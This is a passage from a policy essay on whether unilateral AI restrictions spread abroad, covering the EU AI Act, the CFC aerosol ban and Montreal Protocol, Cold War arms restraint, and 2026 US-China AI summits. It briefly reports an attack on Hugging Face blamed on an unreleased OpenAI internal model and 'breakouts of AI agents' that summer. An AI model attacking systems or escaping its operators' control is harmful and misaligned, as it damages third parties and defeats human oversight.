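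When a government needs a frontier model to defend its own networks, the developer has bargaining power. Bradford's conditions don't capture this limit on market power. In May 2026, for example, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports. There is no public evidence that EU law had delayed Mythos.

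### What other governments copied

Siegmann and Anderljung described several ways EU rules could enter foreign law. Governments may copy the rules because they think they are well designed, because the EU promotes them in international bodies, or because trade deals encourage it. Copying also becomes easier once companies comply with the EU rules, since a similar law at home adds little to their burden. The record of foreign adoption since then is mixed.

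| Place | What resembles the EU's approach | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses and for the largest models; large foreign companies must appoint a local representative | The threshold for the largest models is 10²⁶ operations, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Brazil | A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses | It also contains Brazil's own rules on copyright and payment to creators |
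| Vietnam | A law of December 2025 sorts systems by risk | It gives much more weight to promoting the industry |
| Japan | Very little | A law of 2025 promotes AI and relies on guidance, without fines |
| Canada | A bill of 2022 would have regulated "high-impact" systems | The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the next government preferred a lighter approach |
| US states | Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" systems | Colorado postponed its law, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill |

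These governments mainly borrowed the idea of sorting uses by risk. This approach can protect a job applicant from a biased hiring program, but it has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe. Only South Korea and a few American states adopted binding duties aimed at the largest models. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, before the EU settled the text of its AI Act.

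California's SB 53 and the European code both make developers publish or keep a safety framework and report serious incidents. They may be similar because both drew on policies that the companies had already written, rather than because one copied the other. The European reporting deadlines are also not always the strictest. New York's 72-hour deadline will be shorter than the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches but longer than its two days for disrupted infrastructure, so a company that wanted one routine for all its markets would have to use the shorter deadline for each type of incident.

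### Pressure from Washington and from European industry

After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in summer 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine did not concern frontier AI safety, but almost every company with heavy duties under the AI Act is American, so the Commission must expect a similar reaction if it penalises one of them. Soares reports that campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use their new powers anyway.

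In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, also asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The omnibus partly granted this for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Pressure has therefore affected the Act's timetable more than its frontier rules. The delay may still weaken the de jure effect, because foreign legislatures have less reason to copy rules that the EU has postponed.

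The pressure from Washington could ease. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, thought working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. But Trump remains in office, and trade threats come mainly from the president.

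### Why the Act may not reach training or internal use

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models once a company places them on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus kept this trigger. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. It also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. A model that an American company trains in the United States, uses only in its own laboratory and never sells in Europe may therefore fall outside the Act.

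The attack on Hugging Face raised this problem. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act, but the Commission sent its questions anyway.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the gap is narrower. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that training falls outside the Act until someone puts the result to use, but argues that the law can then apply even inside the company. Its reasoning has three parts:

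1. Inside a company, a model normally runs as part of a larger system, with tools and permissions. The Act's preamble counts a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system that is itself on the market or in service.
2. The Act covers systems that a developer puts into service for its own use in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there. An American company's staff in Dublin could bring an internal system within the law by using it or its results.
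3. The research exemption covers only models with a purely scientific purpose. A model that helps to build the company's next product also has a commercial one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using an AI system to write most of a developer's code might qualify, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

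The Act also regulates development when a company plans to sell in Europe. The company must notify the Commission once it knows that a training run will pass the threshold, and its risk assessment must include dangers that arise during development. Even so, a company can use a model internally well before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for six months.

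Enforcement has the same limit. The Commission's heaviest sanction is to remove a model from the European market, which has little effect on a model that is not sold there. A fine could still hurt a company with other European business, but only if the Act covers the company's conduct. SB 53 avoids that question by expressly mentioning internal use.

### What would settle the question

The best test of the de facto effect would track a practice that the code requires and that companies had not adopted before July 2025. The code's division of responsibility for risk into four roles is a good candidate, because few companies would choose the same four by chance. Researchers could check whether signatories now use these roles in the safety frameworks that govern their models worldwide, or only in documents for the AI Office. They could then compare signatories with frontier developers that don't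 sell in Europe. If only the companies with European customers adopted the four roles, and did so everywhere, the code would be the likely cause.

Researchers would learn even more from a Commission order to change a model. The developer would have to change the model for everyone, make a separate European version or leave the market, and its choice would show how it weighs the costs that Siegmann and Anderljung describe. Release dates could show whether companies are avoiding the EU. If new frontier models start reaching the EU later than Switzerland, which is outside the Act but similar in wealth and language, EU rules would be a plausible reason. Researchers would have to exclude delays that companies blame on privacy or competition law.

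A foreign law would be clear evidence of a de jure effect if it accepted the European code as proof of compliance, or if it adopted the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and cited the Act as its source. Similar wording alone would not be enough. If the Court of Justice decides that the Act covers internal use, the most dangerous stage of development, developers will have to manage its risks before they have a product to sell in Europe. Otherwise, even a strong Brussels effect would leave much of the risk from internal use to the countries where the developers work.

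## The 1978 aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which deplete the ozone layer, from most spray cans, while the big European producing countries kept using them. Nine years later they all signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that has since ended about 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Supporters of unilateral restrictions can cite this as a case in which one country went first and the rest followed. But the ban did not necessarily cause the treaty, and CFCs differ from frontier AI in important ways.

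### From a scientific warning to a treaty

Companies used CFCs to propel sprays, cool refrigerators, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more of this light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

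Sprays were the obvious target because they accounted for over half of American use of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and released the gas immediately. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, and Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies followed. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that American aerosol emissions fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. This 41 percent drop came before the federal ban took effect, so consumers who avoided the sprays caused part of it. The ban may still deserve some credit because, as McDonald (1989) points out in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, manufacturers saw it coming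 and began to switch early.

Federal agencies issued the ban in March 1978. Producers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October, and companies had to stop filling cans with them two months later. The ban covered most of the remaining 300 million pounds of CFCs but exempted some essential products, such as asthma inhalers. Sweden also adopted a ban in 1978, which began to take effect the following June. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989) lists Belgium, Canada and Norway among the other countries that banned CFC sprays. The European Community cut its aerosol use by only 30 percent from the 1976 level.

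In international talks from 1983 to 1985, the US government pushed unsuccessfully for a worldwide aerosol ban. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

Negotiations on limits resumed in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Members had to return CFC production and consumption to 1986 levels in 1989, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels by 1993 and 50 percent by 1998. They later agreed to end production, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

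### World production after the ban

McDonald's production figures cover only companies that reported their output, which leaves out the Soviet Union and China. The reporting companies made 812,522 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, less than 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987. Their output was almost back to its peak within a decade of the aerosol bans.

Little of this growth was leakage, meaning foreign production caused by the ban. Most of it came from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam, which the ban didn't cover and which were growing anyway. CFCs were also expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers built factories near their customers. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that the ban cost American producers 20 percent of the world market. But a country's share falls when its home market shrinks, even if foreign production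 doesn't grow. If American companies make 40 of the world's 100 units and cut their output by 20 units, their share drops from 40 to 25 percent without any leakage.

The ban may have caused some leakage through prices. It left American producers with more factories than they needed, and real CFC prices stayed flat for over a decade. Cheap CFCs probably encouraged other uses and certainly discouraged work on substitutes. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while the old chemicals were available.

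### Did the ban lead to the treaty?

The ban may have helped by showing that substitutes were cheap. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies involved, reported that CFC-free sprays typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than sprays with CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues write in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that Mexico's aerosol industry switched because the alternatives were so much cheaper. But cheap substitutes evidently weren't enough to make Europe follow. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while denying that alternatives existed, and sprays still made up over half of the European Community's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987.

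Europe could halve its use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 just by giving up CFC sprays, which made the treaty easier for it to accept. The United States had already given them up and had to find harder cuts elsewhere. Because the Protocol measured cuts from 1986, it gave no credit for earlier restraint. A country that limits AI development early could lose out in the same way if a later agreement measured everyone's cuts from the year of signing.

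American producers also had a reason to want equal rules abroad, because their European competitors could still sell CFCs for sprays. But they opposed further controls for eight years. DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against such controls in 1980, and the alliance did not accept the idea of a global limit until September 1986.

By then the industry faced the threat of more rules at home. In 1977 Congress had told the EPA to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to endanger health by damaging the ozone layer. An environmental group sued the agency for failing to act, and the settlement required a decision in 1987. Senators also proposed cutting American production by up to 95 percent. In a briefing paper that June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the chief US negotiator, Benedick (1987), called unilateral controls "the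 worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers. The 1978 ban made the threat of such controls more credible. But Benedick's bureau had warned in a late 1986 memo that acting before an agreement could undercut the global effort. The negotiators therefore benefited from the prospect of unilateral rules but did not want the government to adopt them.

Days before the signing, the administration responded to the industry's concern about foreign competitors by demanding that practically every producing country ratify the treaty before it took effect. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1987) accused the administration of turning good environmental policy into bad trade policy. The final text required ratification by only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

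Another possibility is that the ban gave American negotiators standing. Benedick later argued that US leadership was vital to a strong treaty, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). His briefing paper says that West Germany and Japan credited American officials with making them rethink their positions. But the ban had not won over Europe in the talks before Vienna. A worldwide aerosol ban would have required nothing new of the United States and a great deal of Europe, so European governments had reason to see it as self-serving. By May 1987 the US Department of State's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* was warning that even reviving the idea could reopen disputes over fair market shares in which the United States had the most to lose. The new American proposal, a freeze followed by deep cuts, would also restrict American refrigeration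 and foam. Negotiations moved forward after the United States offered to give up more, which fits the theory that leaders persuade others through sacrifice.

The ban may have done little, and later science and DuPont's interests may have decided the matter. The ozone hole alarmed the public before anyone had proved what caused it, and the strongest evidence against CFCs came just after the Protocol was signed. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to authoritative scientific assessments than to the hole. A White House study in May 1987 put the benefits of the first cuts at about 100 times their costs. The study helped overcome opposition in the cabinet, and President Reagan approved the State Department's position the following month.

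DuPont's motives were partly commercial. Its main CFCs earned little by the 1980s, and it expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and face less competition. A company manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review that chemical companies make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life. But customers would switch only if governments restricted the old chemicals. DuPont made less from the switch than it had hoped, because electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions and Congress taxed windfall gains on CFCs.

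The ban had affected DuPont's interests, however. Maxwell and Briscoe trace the low profits on CFCs largely to the collapse of the American aerosol market, which both consumers and the government had caused. The ban probably contributed to the treaty mainly by weakening the CFC business and making further American rules believable. It was clearly not enough by itself, since Europe still refused any new limits seven years later. Nobody can tell whether the ozone hole would have produced a similar treaty without the ban.

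### How the Protocol stopped leakage

The Protocol limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. If it limited only production, a member could close its factories and import the same chemicals. If it limited only consumption, a member could keep making them for export.

Those limits would not have stopped companies from moving to countries outside the treaty, so the negotiators added restrictions on trade with non-members:

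- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993.
- They would then draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-members.
- They would consider a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as televisions. Experts later found this impractical, and members never adopted it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with non-members, so a factory that moved to a non-member would lose its customers in member countries. The United States and the European Community together accounted for about three-quarters of world production and consumption, so few producers could afford to be shut out. Staying outside became less attractive with every country that joined. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) says that the threat was enough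 and members never had to carry it out. The threat was credible because restricting trade would protect members' own industries.

The threat was not enough to bring in poorer countries, which used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each cut by ten years. China and India still stayed out, waiting for help paying for new technology. In 1990 the richer members set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs, and both countries then joined. Barrett reports that the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

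### How CFCs compare with frontier AI

| | CFCs in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays; more expensive but achievable for most other uses | None for general ability; developers can remove or block some dangerous abilities |
| Number of producers | Fewer than half a dozen major companies | About as many leading companies, with others close behind |
| Private gain to the leader | DuPont expected higher profits from substitutes | Rules may favour companies that already comply, but a limit on capability delays the leader's best products |
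| Measurability | Tonnes leaving known factories; instruments measured ozone loss | Large training runs are visible; better methods and internal use are harder to see, and the main danger is a forecast |
| Military value | Small for most CFCs, greater for halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers | Large, for cyberattack, intelligence and weapons |

Frontier AI most closely resembles CFCs in its number of producers. As with CFCs, two powers could settle most of the matter, but they are now the United States and China, which are rivals rather than allies.

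Measurement may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. In 1987 American officials doubted that inspectors could find every hidden CFC factory at a reasonable cost, so the treaty relied heavily on countries' own reports and on trade controls. That was good enough because cheating on a small scale gained a country little and did little harm, whereas a secret frontier model could give its owner much more.

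Military value mattered even in the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals such as halons. In its guidance, the Department of State advised against going beyond a freeze on halons because the armed forces needed them, and the 1987 Protocol contained only a freeze. Members agreed to phase them out a few years later, and Andersen and colleagues describe how armed forces helped develop alternatives. But halons were useful for protecting tanks and aircraft, and a country that gave them up did not give its enemy a better weapon.

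### The best case that the precedent carries over

No one planned the path from the 1978 aerosol ban to a world treaty. A state banned one use of CFCs, the federal government followed, and the threat of further rules changed what companies wanted. In *The Green Spiral*, Kelsey (2014) describes how the moderate first treaty, in 1987, continued this shift by leading companies to invest in substitutes. Those that had invested then gained from stricter rules. By the 1990 meeting of treaty members in London, DuPont had spent nearly $250 million on alternatives. Britain, whose main CFC producer was by then building a factory for substitutes, had moved from resisting strict limits to supporting them.

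AI rules could work similarly. A country that requires audits creates a market for auditors and gives developers a reason to build the tools and teams they need to comply. Companies that have paid for these would want their foreign competitors to face the same requirements. The September 2026 appeals for slower development resemble the CFC industry's change of position 40 years earlier. The leading companies might press much harder for international rules if they expected Congress to restrict them but not their foreign competitors. The aerosol ban didn't save the ozone layer, so on this view it doesn't matter that early AI laws do little to reduce risk.

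### The best case that it does not

The aerosol ban required very little sacrifice. People wanted deodorant and didn't care which gas propelled it, and the new sprays were cheaper. With AI, customers and governments often want the same general ability that creates the danger.

The United States also had good reason to cut CFCs whether or not anyone followed. It made about 30 percent of the reported CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987. If the benefits in the White House study were proportional to the quantity avoided, the United States would have gained about 30 times its costs by making its share of the cuts alone. Even if increases abroad had offset 90 percent of its reduction, it would have gained about three times its costs. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the United States had much better incentives to lead than country A in the earlier two-country game, where A lost by restraining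 itself. No comparable estimate exists for a limit on frontier AI, and the people who would have to adopt such a limit disagree about whether the danger is real.

Waiting for other countries was also easier with aerosols than it would be with AI. American producers lost market share over several years, and the United States gave up no military advantage while it waited for Europe to act. The American lead in AI is a matter of months. A government that limited AI capability and then waited nine years for a treaty would have to repeal the limit long before it was signed or accept that other countries had overtaken it.

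The precedent therefore fits some AI rules much better than others. If developers can remove a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons with little loss to its other abilities, requiring them to do so is similar to requiring aerosol makers to switch propellants. A cap on general ability is closer to a ban on refrigeration before anyone has found another way to keep food cold.

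## Unilateral arms restraint compared with building up to bargain

Arms control is a closer comparison than CFCs, which had little military value, because a country that limits frontier AI may also be giving up weapons and intelligence tools. During the Cold War, governments tried two opposite ways to make a rival hold back. One was to give something up first and invite the rival to do the same. The other was to build a weapon, or threaten to, and then trade it away. Both have worked in some cases and failed in others.

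### Two theories

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that each superpower was too afraid of the other to move first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed a method that he called graduated reciprocation. One side would:

1. announce a small restraint, with a date and a reason
2. carry it out on time, even if the rival has promised nothing
3. invite the rival to take a step of its own
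4. keep enough weapons throughout to retaliate against an attack
5. take a bigger step if the rival responds, and resist firmly if the rival tries to exploit the restraint.

Osgood wanted each step to be clear and easy to check. He also thought a country should keep taking small steps for a while even if its rival doesn't respond, because a suspicious rival will probably think the first one is a trick.

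People who favour bargaining chips think a rival has no reason to make concessions for something it has already received. They would build a weapon the rival fears and offer to give it up in exchange for a similar sacrifice. This works only if the rival believes that the weapon is coming and that its owner would give it up.

The two-country game from the case against acting alone shows why both methods appeal to governments.

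| Situation | A's speed | B's speed | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither makes a move | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A slows slightly, B does not follow | 4.5 | 5 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| A slows slightly, B follows | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A builds up, B gives way | 6 | 4.7 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Both build up | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a small step, A risks only 0.2 and could gain 2.1. B does slightly better in the first round by not following, but if A then returns to a speed of 5, B's payoff falls back to 12.5. Over two rounds, B gets about 29 by matching A and about 27 by not following, so B has a reason to follow as long as A can reverse its step.

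Building up works if B gives way, because B will then make large concessions to get A to slow down. If B builds up as well, both are much worse off. Even when the build-up succeeds, A may keep its extra speed because its payoff is higher than before.

### Five cases of restraint

| Step | What the country gave up | What came back | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's test halt, June 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, as long as others held back too | A treaty banning all but underground tests | Eight weeks |
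| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | The whole offensive programme and its stocks | A treaty that the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke | Almost two and a half years |
| Gorbachev's test moratorium, August 1985 | All nuclear tests, for about 18 months | No American halt until 1992 | Seven years |
| Bush's nuclear initiatives, September 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons on land and at sea | Similar Soviet pledges | Eight days |
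| US pledge on anti-satellite tests, April 2022 | Tests that destroy satellites with missiles | The same pledge from more than 30 countries, but not Russia or China | Under two years |

Kennedy's halt comes closest to Osgood's method. After he announced it in a speech, Soviet newspapers printed the full text and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up their first hotline. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of small steps. But both sides had finished large series of tests the previous year, and Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks that produced the treaty. Both countries also kept testing underground for almost three decades.

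Nixon could give up biological weapons with little military loss because his advisers thought them unreliable and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had stopped. The United States had in fact stopped, but Soviet officials had no convincing way to check.

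Gorbachev's moratorium was easier to check, since seismic stations can detect most underground explosions. It failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing new weapons. American officials also said that they could not verify the halt and that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The halt did help weaken the argument that nobody could verify a ban, because in 1986 Gorbachev let scientists from an American environmental group install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site.

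In 1991 both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, they feared losing control of small nuclear weapons scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. The United States also had little use for short-range missiles in Germany, because their targets now lay in friendly countries. The two sides acted without a treaty or inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

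The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests shows how a restraint can spread widely without being adopted by the countries that matter most. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and had more satellites at risk from debris than any other country. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed a halt to such tests by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against. Most of the countries that made the pledge had never had an anti-satellite weapon.

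### Chips that governments traded, and chips they kept

In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system to shoot down incoming missiles. It survived in the Senate by a single vote that August, partly because supporters argued that it would help American negotiators. Three years later the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites, soon reduced to one. The Soviet Union was ready for such a deal because missile defence was expensive and an attacker could overwhelm it with more warheads. The United States shut down its only Safeguard site after a few months of operation.

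In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its new SS-20 missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987 and removed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. The exchange strongly favored the United States, but it took eight years and a period of severe tension. It is also hard to judge how much the buildup contributed, because the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and he might have accepted a deal in return for less.

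Other weapons intended partly as bargaining chips were never traded away. In the late 1960s the United States developed missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Officials defended them partly as a hedge against Soviet defences and partly as something to bargain with. The United States began to deploy them in 1970, and the Soviet Union had its own by the middle of the decade. Because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, American land-based missiles were in greater danger than before. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

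Kissinger also backed a long-range cruise missile in 1973, when the Pentagon had little enthusiasm for it, to have something to trade. The armed forces came to like the weapon and resisted giving it up. A bargaining chip gains defenders as soon as people have jobs, budgets and war plans that depend on it. The INF Treaty later removed the land-based version of the missile, but the US Navy still uses the sea-launched one, the Tomahawk.

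### Why some attempts worked

The rival's own goals seem to have mattered most. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing was visible and reversible, but it failed because the United States valued testing. Bush's initiatives had almost no verification, yet the Soviet leadership reciprocated within days because it wanted the same thing. The bargaining chips that succeeded also involved weapons that both sides had reason to give up.

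The ability to detect violations mattered more when the rival had something to gain by cheating. Kennedy did not have to trust Khrushchev, because aircraft and ground stations could detect an atmospheric test from far away. Biological weapons were harder to monitor because they could be developed in ordinary-looking laboratories. When restraint required little sacrifice, its failure was bearable. Nixon lost little by renouncing biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them. Kennedy had also made his halt to atmospheric testing conditional, so he could have resumed if the Soviet Union had done so.

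These cases are not enough to estimate a success rate, because historians remember the gestures that led to treaties and the programmes that became famous, but not the many small government moves that nobody noticed.

### Which AI restraints could a rival see?

| Restraint | Could a rival see it? | How quickly could the country reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results and incident reports | Yes | At once, though the rival keeps what it has learned |
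| Postponing the release of a model | The release, yes; use inside the company, no | In a day |
| Pausing a large training run | Only with inspectors or monitoring devices; satellites can show that a data center is running, but not what for | In days |
| Limiting the use of AI in AI research | Only through people inside the company | At once |
| Not building a data center | Yes, by satellite | In about two years |
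| Relaxing chip controls | Yes | Future sales and rentals at once; chips already delivered, probably never |

The restraints that would reduce the most danger are the hardest to verify. A pause in training or a limit on automated research resembles the end of a biological weapons programme, because the same buildings and staff can do permitted or forbidden work. A Chinese official who hears that an American company has paused may react as Alibek's colleagues did. Embedded evaluators could solve this only if China trusted them, so some would probably have to come from neutral countries or from China itself. American companies would resist that for fear of spying.

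Osgood's fourth condition, a secure defence, is also harder to meet with AI. In the 1960s a country with missiles hidden in submarines could give up a few weapons and still retaliate. The United States would keep its nuclear weapons during an AI pause, but nobody knows whether they would deter a rival with far better AI. A short pause limits the risk, because two weeks would use up about 6 to 12 percent of a four-to-eight-month lead if the rival kept moving at the same speed.

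Anthropic tried something similar with its competitors by being the first to let in embedded evaluators, and the White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. Amodei also says that when recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then often take more interest in it. This is his account of his own company's influence. American companies compete for staff much less with Chinese companies than with each other, so this pressure would hardly reach China.

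### Could anyone trade computing power or chip controls?

American data centers would make poor bargaining chips. Private companies own and profit from them, so the government would have to persuade or compel the owners to give them up. By the time a negotiation ended, hospitals, banks and the armed forces would depend on them too. China could also respond by building more of its own, as the Soviet Union did with multiple-warhead missiles. The two governments would have a better chance of trading limits on future training runs, which have fewer defenders than running data centers.

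Chip controls are easier to trade because the US government can change them without buying out an owner. The late-2025 deals on rare earths and the H200 show that Washington will relax its controls in exchange for minerals and money. It has not publicly offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI.

China may not concede much for the chips now on offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few H200 orders because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China would presumably value better chips or chipmaking machines more, but it would keep them even if it later broke the deal, so a large sale would not meet Osgood's test of a small and reversible step.

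Rented computing power would suit a trial better. For example, the United States could license a Chinese developer to use a fixed amount of computing power in Malaysia in return for outside safety tests of its models, and cut off access if the tests stopped. The November rule on remote access was meant to restrict China, but it gives Washington a licence it could trade this way. Supporters of the controls such as Amodei, who wants to keep them even during safety talks with China, would probably object.

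### The summit of September 2026 and what followed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

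The two governments left the terms vague. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

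Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In a more positive speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

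Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new restrictions on chips and remote access took effect. The Commerce Department had announced them three days earlier. Xi still received Trump warmly and, for the first time since taking power, went to the airport to welcome a foreign leader (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

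The next day, Bessent announced the main result, an agreement between the leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can inspect the other's command systems, and the limit on AI acting alone depends on what counts as "major". Both armed forces also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, so the promise may require little sacrifice.

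The summits produced talks but hardly any of the reciprocal restraint described in Osgood's theory. Neither government stopped doing something and invited the other to follow. The American chip rule is closer to building up to bargain, but Bessent presented it as a way to protect the American lead, not as something to trade. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that limited cooperation can survive such pressure. This doesn't show that the pressure produced the cooperation, since the two sides had planned the dialogue in September.

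The 1963 hotline also required no disarmament, and the test ban followed within weeks. But Kennedy had halted atmospheric tests ten days before the two governments agreed to the hotline, so Khrushchev could judge him by his actions as well as his words. Nobody has yet taken a comparable step to accompany the AI channel.

### What a first step could look like

To make the channel work, the United States could start by announcing a date by which it will send China a technical account of the summer's breakouts of AI agents, leaving out details that would help an attacker. For the following six months, it would report any similar incident within 72 hours, using a published definition, and invite China to do the same. Chinese experts could check the account against what outside victims and researchers had already found. The United States would lose little, and it could stop after six months.

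The government can share over the hotline only what it knows, and no federal law requires developers to report such incidents to it. A law that did would make the hotline more useful, even if China had no such law.

A good sign that the step had worked would be a Chinese report, within those six months, of a serious incident at a Chinese developer that outsiders had not discovered, because China would be accepting some embarrassment and giving the United States information it could use. An offer to let foreign experts check the report would be stronger evidence. A polite statement, or a report of something already in the newspapers, would not show that the step had worked.

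The United States could then try restraining development by having its leading companies each postpone one large training run for 30 days. Evaluators acceptable to both countries would confirm that the chips were not training another frontier model, and the United States would ask China to arrange a similar delay. A matching delay that the evaluators could confirm would justify a longer one. If China refused access or sped up its own training, the American companies could start their runs after the 30 days. The two leaders' next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, would be an early chance to propose the exchange of incident reports.

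## How much a national lead matters, and what a rival does when the leader slows

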